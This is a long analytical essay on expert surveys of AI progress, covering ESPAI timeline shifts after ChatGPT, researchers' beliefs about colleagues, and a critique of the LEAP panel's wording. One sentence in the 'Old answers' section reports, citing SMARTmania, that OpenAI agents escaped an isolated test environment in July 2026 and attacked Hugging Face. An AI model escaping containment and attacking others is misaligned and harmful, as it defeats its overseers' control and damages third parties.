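(Adamczewski lists 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL under the original method, although the published date is 2116.)

Almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling the two questions, since the other changes barely affect the 50% dates. One of those changes, taking the median, moves the 20% dates later and the 80% dates earlier, because a minority with extreme views no longer pulls the ends of the curve outward.

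Pooling is a reasonable choice for a single wave. Adamczewski argues that people will repeat one headline date whatever the researchers do, and that publishing two lets everyone pick the one they like. But adopting pooling partway through a series would be badly misleading. Comparing the old HLMI date of 2060 for 2022 with the pooled date of 2073 for 2023 would make it look as if researchers had become 13 years more pessimistic about progress, when both of their forecasts had moved sharply earlier.

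The remedy is to recalculate the results of every wave whenever the method changes, which has become much easier. Earlier analysts had to run notebooks by hand, in an order that nobody had written down. Adamczewski replaced these with open-source code that anyone can run, and AI Impacts planned to use it for later waves. In AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Ben Weinstein-Raun recommended the code to outside researchers. The 2042 date from the fourth wave is for HLMI alone, so it is comparable with 2047, not 2073.

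In the fixed-years format, the last year covered by the HLMI question was 2056 in the 2016 survey and 2063 in the 2023 survey. A higher probability in 2023 could therefore reflect the seven extra years rather than a change in opinion. To compare the surveys for the same calendar year, analysts have to estimate answers for years that respondents weren't asked about.

An average can also hide whose opinions changed. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 from respondents' curves, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. If the average for 2080 rises from 40% to 50%, everyone may have become slightly more confident, or a tenth of the field may have moved from near zero to near 100%. Publishing the spread of answers for each survey would help readers distinguish these cases, and Adamczewski recommends showing at least the middle half of the answers.

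### Opinions that did not follow the dates

Although the forecast dates for HLMI became earlier, several other answers hardly changed or changed in a direction that few would have predicted from the dates.

Respondents have also judged the argument for an "intelligence explosion", that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Over those seven years, researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but their views of what would follow it changed little. However, the median chance they gave of machines becoming vastly better than humans at every profession within 30 years of HLMI rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in the next two waves.

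Grace and colleagues asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. The share who chose the second half fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022, then rose to 60% in 2023. Most respondents in every wave thought their area had sped up, but the share was smaller in 2023 than in 2016, even though respondents in 2023 expected HLMI far sooner than before.

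The median chance that respondents gave of an "extremely good" long-run result from HLMI fell from 20% in the 2016 survey to 10% when AI Impacts asked again in 2022. The median chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, as Portfolio reports.

A small shift in opinion can produce that doubling. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump straight to 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents to this question gave at least a 10% chance. In 2024, 51% did, across three versions of the question combined. The median doubled because this rise of four percentage points took the share past one half. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the 2024 answers ran from 1% to 25%. The disagreement within that survey was therefore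 far larger than the change since the previous one. For questions like this, the share of people above a fixed threshold is a better measure of change than the median.

Support for AI safety research has grown more steadily. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give it more priority. The share was nearly 70% in 2022, about 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The share who chose "much more" had risen a great deal since 2016, according to an AI Impacts post quoted by the news site DailyAI.

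These percentages probably understate the change, because respondents say whether safety research should have more or less priority than it has now, and there was much more of it in 2024 than in 2016. A researcher whose ideal level of funding stayed fixed would have become less likely to ask for more as the field grew. The share asking for more rose anyway, so many people must have raised their idea of how much is enough.

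The question about the best pace of AI development has the same moving baseline. In 2024, 34% of respondents said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower progress. The total for slower progress was almost unchanged from 35% in 2023, but the share who wanted *much* slower progress grew from 5% to 9%.

### Old answers and faster surveys

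AI Impacts finished collecting answers for the third wave on 24 October 2023 and released a preprint in early January 2024, less than three months later. At the end of October 2025, the AI Impacts FAQ still listed the fourth wave's results as "coming soon", and the answers were 21 months old by the time the results appeared.

How much the age of the data matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Portfolio writes that it does not reduce the data's significance. That is fair for Portfolio's own argument, because the article uses the results to show that researchers' worries about AI are not new, and old survey answers are the right evidence for that.

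The surveys are much weaker evidence of what researchers think now. The HLMI date fell by five years in the fourteen months before the fourth wave. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have reached about 2034 by the time AI Impacts published the wave's figure of 2042. Nobody knows whether it did, but the date could have changed more during the delay before publication than the five years the wave recorded.

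Much also happened after the respondents answered. SMARTmania recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face, and how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September. An article from that month that cites the 34% who wanted slower progress is reporting opinions given before either event.

Some surveys run more often than the ESPAI, but each lacks something that the ESPAI has. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it can distinguish changes in their opinions from changes in who is on the panel, and can show whether a shift came before or after a particular event. However, its expert median includes economists' views on AGI, so a change in the median does not necessarily mean that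 AI researchers have changed their minds.

Repeated questioning may also change the people who take part. Someone who makes forecasts every month will probably read more about AI progress and think harder about probabilities than she did before she joined. After two years she may forecast better but be less representative of her colleagues. Members who lose interest will drop out, and the ones who stay may be those who find the subject most exciting or most worrying.

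Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, is faster still. Its users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site updates the combined forecast immediately. But anyone can join, so the people forecasting AGI after a famous product launch may not be the same people who were forecasting it a month earlier. If the predicted date suddenly moves closer, the cause could be existing users changing their minds or enthusiastic new users arriving. The users also aren't a sample of AI researchers, so their forecasts can't substitute for the ESPAI's between waves.

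AI Impacts could track changes in opinion more quickly, while still surveying the same population, by sending only the HLMI question every few months to a few hundred randomly chosen authors from its existing lists. With 400 answers in the fixed-probabilities format each time, the margin of error on a change between two rounds would be around five years. That is too large to detect small changes, but it would have been enough to detect the change between 2022 and 2023. If some authors received the question twice, the survey would also show how much individual researchers' answers change when the average does not.

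## What the surveys show about researchers' response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the second and third waves of the ESPAI, and the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier over the same interval. This does not establish that the release caused the shift, because AI Impacts did not design the waves to test its effect and other things also happened between them.

### The calendar

| Date | Event |
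|---|---|
| 12 June–3 August 2022 | Second wave of the ESPAI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model, and the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training anything more powerful |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a short statement, signed by many prominent researchers, on the risk of extinction from AI |
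| 5–24 October 2023 | Third wave of the ESPAI |

The last responses to the second wave came in almost four months before ChatGPT was released. An email announced the third wave on 5 October 2023, and the first invitations went out on 11 October, more than ten months after the release. By then, respondents had had time to try ChatGPT and get used to it. Their answers probably reflect more lasting views than the excitement of the first weeks, but they also reflect other events of those ten months.

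Grace and colleagues mention several of these events as background to the third wave. They also cite a White House executive order on AI, but President Biden signed it on 30 October, six days after the survey closed, so it can't have influenced anyone's answers.

### How far the dates moved

The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier over the same interval. Based on tests by Grace and colleagues, chance is a poor explanation for either shift (*p* = .0001 for HLMI and .0052 for FAOL). The 13-year figure for HLMI slightly overstates the move. The published waits were 37 years from mid-2022 and 24 years from October 2023, which puts the move closer to 12 years.

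Forecasts for the narrower tasks moved much less, by an average of 1.0 year. The paper gives a standard error of 0.18 years for that average, but its standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks implies a standard error of about 0.35. The estimate is therefore less precise than reported, though still nearly three standard errors from zero.

### What an equal shrinkage suggests

The expected waits for HLMI and FAOL each fell by about 35%. The match is striking because different people answered the two questions and their dates were about a century apart. It is what we would expect if researchers had come to believe that AI progress would be about 1.5 times as fast as they previously thought. That would shorten both the 37-year wait for HLMI and the 142-year wait for FAOL by a third.

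The same pattern could also come from respondents who had no view about speed but felt that AI was closer, and so gave a smaller number than they would have a year earlier. The match may be partly luck, too. In the fixed-probabilities format, the average wait for FAOL fell by 38 years, but the margin of error runs from 13 to 62 years.

The wait also seems to have shrunk proportionally more for early dates than for late ones. At the 10% mark, the wait for HLMI fell from about seven years to four (roughly 43%), and the wait for FAOL fell from 28 years to 14 (roughly 50%). Rounding to whole years makes the HLMI percentage very rough.

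The share of researchers who reported faster progress in their own areas rose by only four percentage points. It might have risen more if researchers had concluded that the field was speeding up. But the question covers a whole career, and someone working in an area far from language models could answer "no change" while thinking that AI in general had accelerated.

### Specific learning or a change of mood

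Researchers may have learned from ChatGPT that language models could already do more than they had realized. If so, forecasts for language and coding tasks should have moved clearly earlier, while forecasts for folding laundry or building LEGO sets should have stayed about where they were. Alternatively, researchers may have come to feel that AI as a whole was moving faster, in which case forecasts for all tasks, including robotics, should have moved earlier.

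Specialists may not have learned much from ChatGPT itself, because it was closely related to InstructGPT, which OpenAI had described in early 2022, before the second wave. Many respondents must have known that such systems existed. But reading about a system is different from using it every day, and most authors at the six venues do not work on language models.

Grace and colleagues publish the change in the average wait for each task, leaving out the most extreme answers and using only the fixed-probabilities format. Sorting the 32 tasks into groups and averaging the changes gives the following:

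| Group | Tasks | Average fall in the wait | Smallest and largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and speech | 11 | 2.7 years | 1.2 and 6.1 |
| Composing songs | 2 | 2.5 years | 2.4 and 2.6 |
| Simple code and sorting | 2 | 1.7 years | 0.9 and 2.5 |
| Physical work by robots | 3 | 1.3 years | −0.4 and 3.5 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 years | 0.2 and 1.9 |
| Games | 8 | 1.0 year | −0.5 and 2.4 |
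| Mathematics and physics | 3 | −0.2 years | −3.5 and 2.9 |

The midpoints of the two survey waves were about 1.3 years apart. If researchers had kept the same expected dates, their estimates of the years remaining would all have fallen by that much. Allowing for this, they moved their expected dates for language tasks about a year and a half earlier and kept their dates for robot tasks the same, as the specific-learning explanation predicts.

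The evidence for a difference between groups of tasks is weaker than it appears in the table. If the published margins of error are treated as independent, the average fall is 2.7 ± 0.9 years for text and speech tasks and 1.3 ± 1.9 years for robot tasks, so the two ranges overlap. The evidence is stronger when text and speech tasks are compared with the other 21 tasks combined, for which the average fall is 1.1 ± 0.8 years. Even in that comparison, anyone who groups the tasks after seeing the results has some freedom to produce a pattern.

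Individual tasks mostly fit this pattern. The predicted time until AI can write a novel good enough for the New York Times bestseller list fell most, by 6.1 years, and this is the only fall too large, given the margin of error, to be just the passage of time. The second-largest fall, 5.0 years, was for answering factual questions that have no settled answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct. Predictions for LEGO assembly and laundry hardly changed. But the third-largest fall, 3.5 years, was for a two-legged robot that can beat the fastest human runners over five kilometers of city streets, and a chatbot provides little evidence about when that will be possible.

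The expected wait for AI to write a high-school history essay fell by only 1.2 years, although ChatGPT could plainly write one. The drop was probably small because respondents in 2022 already expected AI to write such essays within a few years, which left little room for the wait to fall. The small drop is therefore weak evidence against specific learning, and the tasks that ChatGPT demonstrated most directly are the worst ones for detecting its effect.

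In 2023, AI Impacts asked for the first time about the most relevant coding tasks, which were building a payment-processing website, fine-tuning a language model and patching a security flaw, so these also have no earlier forecasts for comparison. The only programming task in both waves is writing simple Python code for algorithms such as quicksort. The predicted wait until AI can do it fell by 2.5 years, but the margin of error includes zero.

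### The jobs, and why HLMI moved so far

The forecasts for occupations distinguish more clearly between the two explanations. In the fixed-probabilities format, the expected wait until automation fell by 22 years for AI researchers, 6 for surgeons and 3.5 for retail salespeople. It did not fall for truck drivers (*p* = .91). Grace and colleagues write that the combined forecasts for all four occupations moved earlier, so the two formats may have produced different results for truck drivers.

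Researchers' forecasts for truck drivers did not shorten along with their forecasts for AI research, as they should have if a general mood had cut every wait by 35%. Even if the average wait for truck drivers in this format was only seven years in 2023, a 35% fall would have taken almost four years off the 2022 figure. The margin of error allows a fall of 2.4 years at most.

But learning about language alone can't explain the HLMI result. Machines reach HLMI only when they can do every task, so its date is the date of the slowest one:

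*T*(HLMI) = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, … , *T*ₙ)

The HLMI date depends on the tasks a researcher expects machines to master last. If a researcher thinks that machines will write novels in 2030 and do surgery in 2060, changing the first date to 2025 leaves HLMI at 2060. To move the HLMI date by 13 years, respondents had to change their minds about the tasks they considered hardest, and they did. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they put its automation 32 years closer than respondents had the year before.

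A researcher who sees a chatbot write code may conclude that AI will soon speed up AI research, and that everything else, including the hardest tasks, will then come sooner. The 22-year fall in the forecast for automating AI researchers' jobs fits this. But ESPAI respondents also judged a similar argument, the intelligence explosion, and their median answer in 2023 was still "about even chance". If ChatGPT had persuaded many of them that AI would accelerate its own development, that answer should probably have changed.

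The most plausible account combines the two explanations. Researchers seem to have learned something about language tasks in particular, and many also lowered their estimate of how long the remaining, harder problems would take. The second change is sensible even if it is called a "mood", because when one hard problem is solved sooner than expected, there is reason to be less sure that the others will stay unsolved for long.

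### Other possible causes

Even if respondents learned something specific, they may not have learned it from ChatGPT. Between the close of the second wave and ChatGPT's release, Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion and OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system. The predicted wait for transcribing accented speech in a noisy room fell by 2.7 years (*p* = .01), which Whisper explains at least as well as ChatGPT, a chatbot that worked with text. The effects of GPT-4 are even harder to separate from those of ChatGPT, because many respondents would have used both by October 2023 and no survey question distinguishes between them.

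The open letter and the extinction statement are less convincing as causes. Both warned about danger, so if they had shaped respondents' answers, estimates of very bad outcomes should have risen. Instead, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The average probability of extreme outcomes, both good and bad, declined slightly. The letter and the statement could still have made short timelines seem more respectable without making anyone more afraid, but nothing in the survey shows that they did.

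Public attention could have affected the answers in a simpler way. In 2023 researchers heard about human-level AI from journalists, politicians and relatives, so those who answered with whatever came to mind would have had different things in mind than in 2022. Their answers would really have changed, but more because of the amount of talk than because of any evidence about machines. The survey did not measure how much of this talk each respondent had heard.

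The expansion from two venues to six is the easiest alternative explanation to dismiss, because respondents from the old and new venues gave HLMI and FAOL dates that differed far too little to explain the shift. Their forecasts for narrower tasks were also close, differing by more than a year on only two tasks, telephone banking (1.3 years) and outperforming professional testers on all Atari games (4.5 years).

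Changes to the questionnaire are harder to rule out as a cause of the earlier dates. AI Impacts kept nearly all the wording but made "some changes to the order and flow of the questions". Question order can affect answers, and nobody has tested whether the new order affected the dates. The analysts also changed how they entered answers of "never". In 2022 they replaced them with the largest number any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. That change could only have made the 2023 dates later, so it can't explain the shift.

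A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. By October 2023 every AI researcher had heard of ChatGPT, so nobody can observe what the field would have said without it.

### Earlier changes

The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, which gives a rough baseline for how much it might have moved without ChatGPT. At that rate, it would have moved about two and a half months earlier between the second and third waves. The actual shift was a clear break from that average, although the average could hide larger swings in both directions.

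The break is less clear for full automation of labor (FAOL). Its forecast date moved more than 25 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Only 202 people answered the question in 2022, and if chance made that year's date unusually late, part of the 2023 shift was a return to normal. The 2023 date is only about 20 years earlier than the 2016 date.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is an earlier case of researchers responding to progress in language models. Their main example is the forecast for when AI would write a bestselling novel, which moved from 2059 to 2034. They argue that this must reflect a real change of belief, because the 2019 question required the book to reach the bestseller list, not just be good enough for it.

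That is too strong. Only 27 people gave a date for the novel in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in two of the tests (*p* = .055 and .074). Averaging probabilities, as the ESPAI does, reduces the drop in the date from 25 years to 15. The fixed-years format also changed, from 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 to 1, 5 and 10 in 2019, which may have encouraged respondents to think in shorter periods.

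The direction of the change survives these doubts better than its size. The fixed-probabilities format kept the same three probabilities, and there the median wait for the novel fell from 30 years to 15. In the other format, the median chance of success within ten years rose from 1% to 20%. (One person in that format-matched group dated the novel in both surveys. Her or his wait went from 50 years to 70.)

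The other tasks make progress in language models a less obvious explanation. The forecast dates for translation, telephone banking and history essays moved later between 2016 and 2019, although the 2019 essay had to satisfy a college teacher instead of a high-school one. The date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest moved 29 years earlier, more than the date for the novel did, and the date for LEGO assembly moved 7 years earlier.

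Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the predicted date for an AI-written novel moved decades earlier, but the date for human-level AI barely changed, going from 2058 to 2060 when Zhang and colleagues analyzed both surveys by the same method. Researchers apparently could change their minds about what language models would do without changing their minds about AI as a whole. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT, they had changed their minds about both. This contrast is the surveys' best evidence that the response to ChatGPT went beyond language, but it is tentative because the 2016 and 2019 samples were small.

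### How a survey could isolate one event

A panel that answered the same questions every month would narrow the possible causes. If its members' forecast dates had been steady until November 2022 and had moved earlier in December, GPT-4 and the letters could not have been responsible. If the shift had come in April 2023, ChatGPT alone would be an unlikely cause. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel, but it started too late to record the response to ChatGPT.

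Asking the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that answers vary between people with a standard deviation of *σ*, and that each person's successive answers have a correlation of *ρ*. With *n* people, the margin of error on the average change is about

1.96 × *σ* × √(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

For 200 people and a *σ* of 30 years, two fresh samples (*ρ* = 0) give a margin of error of 5.9 years, while a panel with a *ρ* of 0.8 gives 2.6 years. If many respondents make up a new answer each time, *ρ* will be low and the panel loses most of this advantage, but the organizers would at least learn that from the data.

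Zhang and colleagues recommend following larger groups of researchers for longer than three years. They also suggest checking whether forecasts change before major advances, not only after them. If researchers had started to shorten their timelines in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that would suggest they had anticipated the advance, and their forecasts would deserve more trust.

Monthly answers would still not separate events that fall close together, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and the open letter dated 22 March. To separate them, the survey needs tasks that one event should affect and the other should not. The organizers could choose these tasks in advance, subtract the change for physical tasks from the change for language tasks, and treat the remainder as the effect of progress in language models. For the groups in the table above, the remainder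 is 2.7 − 1.3 = 1.4 years, with a margin of about two years. A few hundred more answers per task would make the comparison informative.

Organizers can also prepare for unforeseen events by sending invitations in random batches over several months. AI Impacts did this on a small scale in 2023, when it wrote to 2,006 randomly chosen addresses on 11 October and to the rest on 15 October. If a company had released a startling new model on 14 October, the people who had already answered would have formed a comparison group.

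## What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers hold second-order beliefs, which here means beliefs about what their colleagues believe. A researcher may think that HLMI is 20 years away and also that most of her colleagues would laugh at the idea. She can be wrong about her colleagues even if everyone in the field is sure of their own opinion.

Suppose eight of the ten people in a laboratory take the 20-year date seriously, but each of the eight assumes that hardly anyone else does and so never mentions it. The silence then seems to confirm the assumption. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think. To detect it, survey organizers have to ask people for both their own opinions and their guesses about their colleagues' opinions, then compare the two. Opinions alone would not show that the eight misjudge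 their colleagues, and without the opinions, the organizers could not tell that a guess of one or two in ten was wrong.

### Asking for opinions and guesses together

The method comes from philosophy. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) argue that a field's received wisdom, the views its members can assume without defending them, probably depends on "what most people believe most people believe". For their PhilPapers Survey, they asked 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments for their positions on thirty questions, and 931 completed it. In a companion "metasurvey", philosophers guessed what percentage of the group would choose each answer. Guessing takes more effort than giving an opinion, and only 216 members of the group completed the metasurvey.

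In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) adapted the method for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. They ran their survey in May and June 2022, around the start of the ESPAI's second wave and half a year before ChatGPT's release. They targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 (about 5%) took part.

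Respondents read 32 statements and agreed or disagreed with each, strongly or weakly. The form had no neutral option, but respondents could say that a statement was ill-posed or that they knew too little about it. After each group of statements, they guessed what share of the qualifying researchers would agree, choosing one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues calculated the average guess by treating each range as its midpoint. The table gives the four statements about AGI and major risks, followed by six of those whose support respondents misjudged most.

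| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale modeling is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
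| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and more accurate models can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% |
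| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |

Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whichever definition they preferred. Respondents who guessed their colleagues' views on AGI were therefore partly guessing what those colleagues meant by the term. Even so, the answers were consistent with each other. Among respondents who considered AGI a priority, 74% thought recent work was a step towards it, compared with 37% of those who did not.

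### Wrong guesses and blind guesses

The average guesses about AGI were almost exactly right, and Michael and colleagues conclude that the field knows AGI is controversial. That is probably true, but these two results are weak evidence for it, because respondents who knew nothing about their colleagues and picked ranges at random would have averaged 50%, only seven or eight points from the truth. The result for catastrophe is more impressive because the average guess (37%) and the true share (36%) were both well below 50%. Respondents seem to have had some idea how common this worry was.

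Blind guessing also complicates the largest error in the survey, on scaling. An average guess of 47% looks as if researchers thought that nearly half their colleagues believed in scaling. But suppose that a share *s* of respondents chose the correct range, with its midpoint of 10%, and everyone else picked at random. The average guess would then be

10 × *s* + 50 × (1 − *s*)

which equals 47 if *s* is 7.5%. Respondents clearly didn't know how few of their colleagues held this view. They may not have had a shared false belief that it was popular, and Michael and colleagues do report that the guesses varied a great deal.

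The smaller errors about linguistics and explainable models are better evidence of a shared false belief. In 2022, 61% of respondents thought one of the most-cited systems of 2030 would probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science, but on average they guessed that 42% of their colleagues would agree. Blind guesses can pull an average towards 50% but not past it, so respondents must have leaned towards thinking their colleagues rejected the idea. The same reasoning applies to research on explainable models, where opinion split evenly and the average guess was 36%.

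An average can't show how many individuals were wrong, which matters if pluralistic ignorance means that most members of a group misjudge it. Only 11% of respondents chose the correct range, 80–100%, for agreement with the statement about drawing more on other fields. The true figure was 82%, so nearly nine in ten underestimated the agreement, though anyone who chose 60–80% came close.

More confident respondents did not guess more accurately. The 5% who were completely confident missed by an average of 20.9 percentage points, the most of any group. Those who were slightly confident missed by the least, an average of 18.5 points.

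### Whether the respondents were typical

A guess about colleagues' views can look wrong because the survey's sample doesn't represent the field. Respondents were guessing about all 6,323 qualifying researchers, but Michael and colleagues could compare their guesses only with the answers of the 327 who took part. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Twitter was the most common way respondents heard about the survey.

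Differences between the respondents and the wider field are unlikely to explain the biggest errors. For the guess about scaling to be correct, about 49% of the researchers who did not take part would have to hold a view that only 17% of respondents held. Academics supplied 73% of the answers and were more likely than people in industry to favor learning from other fields (85% against 68%), but even the industry figure is well above the average guess of 53%.

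Wording may explain part of the error on scaling. The full statement was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to practically solve "any important real-world problem" in NLP, given whatever computing power and data could exist this century. Respondents who guessed quickly may have thought of colleagues who are enthusiastic about large models in general, but many of those colleagues would reject a claim that strong.

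Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe because they mostly talk to similar people and because controversial voices reach the most people on social media. The direction of the errors is consistent with the attention large models were getting in 2022. Both the researchers' opinions and their guesses about colleagues' opinions may have changed since ChatGPT, so the figures describe NLP researchers in 2022, not AI researchers today.

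The philosophers made both kinds of error too. Bourget and Chalmers report in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that on sixteen of the thirty questions, the philosophers correctly predicted the majority view but underestimated its support, as a mixture of knowledge and blind guessing would produce. On four questions they named the wrong view as the leading one, an error that blind guessing alone can't produce. For example, they expected their colleagues to favor the subjective view of aesthetic value over the objective one by 68% to 32%, but 54% favored the objective view and 45% the subjective one.

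### The ESPAI question about misunderstandings

AI Impacts asks ESPAI respondents to what extent people's concerns about AI rest on misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent". Respondents were judging why people worry, not estimating how many do, so their answers don't measure second-order beliefs. "People" could also mean journalists, voters or other researchers. AI Impacts therefore has no true figure to compare the answers with and can't use them to detect pluralistic ignorance.

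Nor does it show that most researchers dismiss worries about AI, given the 86% in the same wave who thought that AI-spread misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. If both percentages hold for the same population, the share who gave both answers must be at least

86% + 55% − 100% = 41%

These researchers' views are consistent, because a person can think a worry is justified and also think that most people who have it don't understand the technology.

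The question measures researchers' opinion of the public debate, which is fairly low. To learn whether researchers misjudge each other, AI Impacts could ask them to guess what share of fellow respondents give human extinction or a similar catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The true share in 2023 was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. If the average guess were 15%, researchers would be underestimating how many of their colleagues share the worry. The NLP result on catastrophe is a reason to expect a more accurate guess than that, though it comes from a different population and a vaguer question.

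### A panel that forecasts its own answers

The Forecasting Research Institute asks members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to predict what panelists will say in future. The institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to continue the monthly rounds through 2028. At launch, its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, alongside 60 superforecasters. Computer scientists made up less than a quarter of the experts.

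In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale whose top level is an impact comparable to the rise of humans. The institute reported that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. That suggests their views were not random, although one level is a generous margin when the experts' average was about 8 out of 10 both times.

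The institute asks about panelists because a vote gives it a definite result to score, even if people never agree on whether AGI has arrived or whether progress has been rapid.

The AGI forecasts concern when a majority of panelists will agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the panel's median date is 2050, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

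Without that condition, the chance of a majority by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date around 2057. This is approximate because the medians for different questions can come from different people. Anyone who reports that experts expect AGI "by 2050" omits the condition and treats a prediction about opinion as a prediction about when AGI will arrive.

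### A share reported as a probability

The institute made a related mistake itself. In the panel's first round, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Members predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% to choose "rapid". When the institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

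Yarrow Bouchard challenged this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard first complained that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, which could have pushed people's answers upward. In an addition dated 20 November, Bouchard argued that the answers were not probabilities. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

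Bouchard also imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Bouchard argued that someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 100%, and someone who thinks the chance is 49% should answer 0%. But that is the best strategy only for a forecaster who wants to name the most likely share. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute scores answers by their squared error. Under that rule, the best answer is the average share a person expects, so someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance should answer 51%.

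The institute's first wording would have been defensible if every panelist in 2030 were sure to agree, correctly, about what had happened. But panelists are unlikely to agree about the pace of AI the way volcanologists would agree about an eruption. One of the report's authors told Bouchard that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while Bouchard thought it described far too much progress to expect by 2030.

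Call a member's probability of rapid progress *p*. Let *r* be the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *q* the share she expects to choose it anyway if progress is not. The average share she expects is

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

Three invented panelists show how little this reveals about *p*.

| Panelist | Chance of rapid progress (*p*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (*r*) | Share choosing "rapid" if it does not (*q*) | Expected share |
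|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 77% | 17% | 23% |
| Ben | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Chloe | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

All three should answer 23%, although Chloe thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Ana does. Ana expects some panelists to call progress rapid almost no matter what happens, while Chloe expects half of them not to recognize rapid progress if it happens. Ben trusts the panel completely, so he is the only one whose answer matches his own probability of rapid progress.

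### The correction, and what it left open

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording by early December 2025. According to the revised report, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The new wording describes the question correctly, but some members may have answered a different one. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and a superforecaster who took part later said he had misread it. As titotal observes, the institute's own staff confused the share with the probability, so many members probably did too. The 23% probably mixes probabilities and predicted shares, in unknown proportions.

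Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking panelists to predict each other's answers. In his example, a stubborn panelist named Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, but his prediction of what his peers will say is still useful, and the institute can reward him if it is accurate. titotal replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panelists to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think the panelists will answer at random. Karger also objected that this problem had no large effect on the report's findings. That is fair for the report as a whole, since this was one of 18 questions, but it was among the few about AI progress in general, and the institute had quoted its result prominently.

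A reader of titotal's post offered another defence, saying that survey designers sometimes ask what others think because people answer more honestly about others than about themselves. This works only if people know roughly what others think. If Michael and colleagues had asked NLP researchers only about their peers' views, they would have estimated support for scaling at 47% instead of 17%.

titotal recommends asking for the probability of rapid progress directly and adding separate questions about the panel's vote that the institute can score. The institute could then see how far each member trusts the others to recognize rapid progress.

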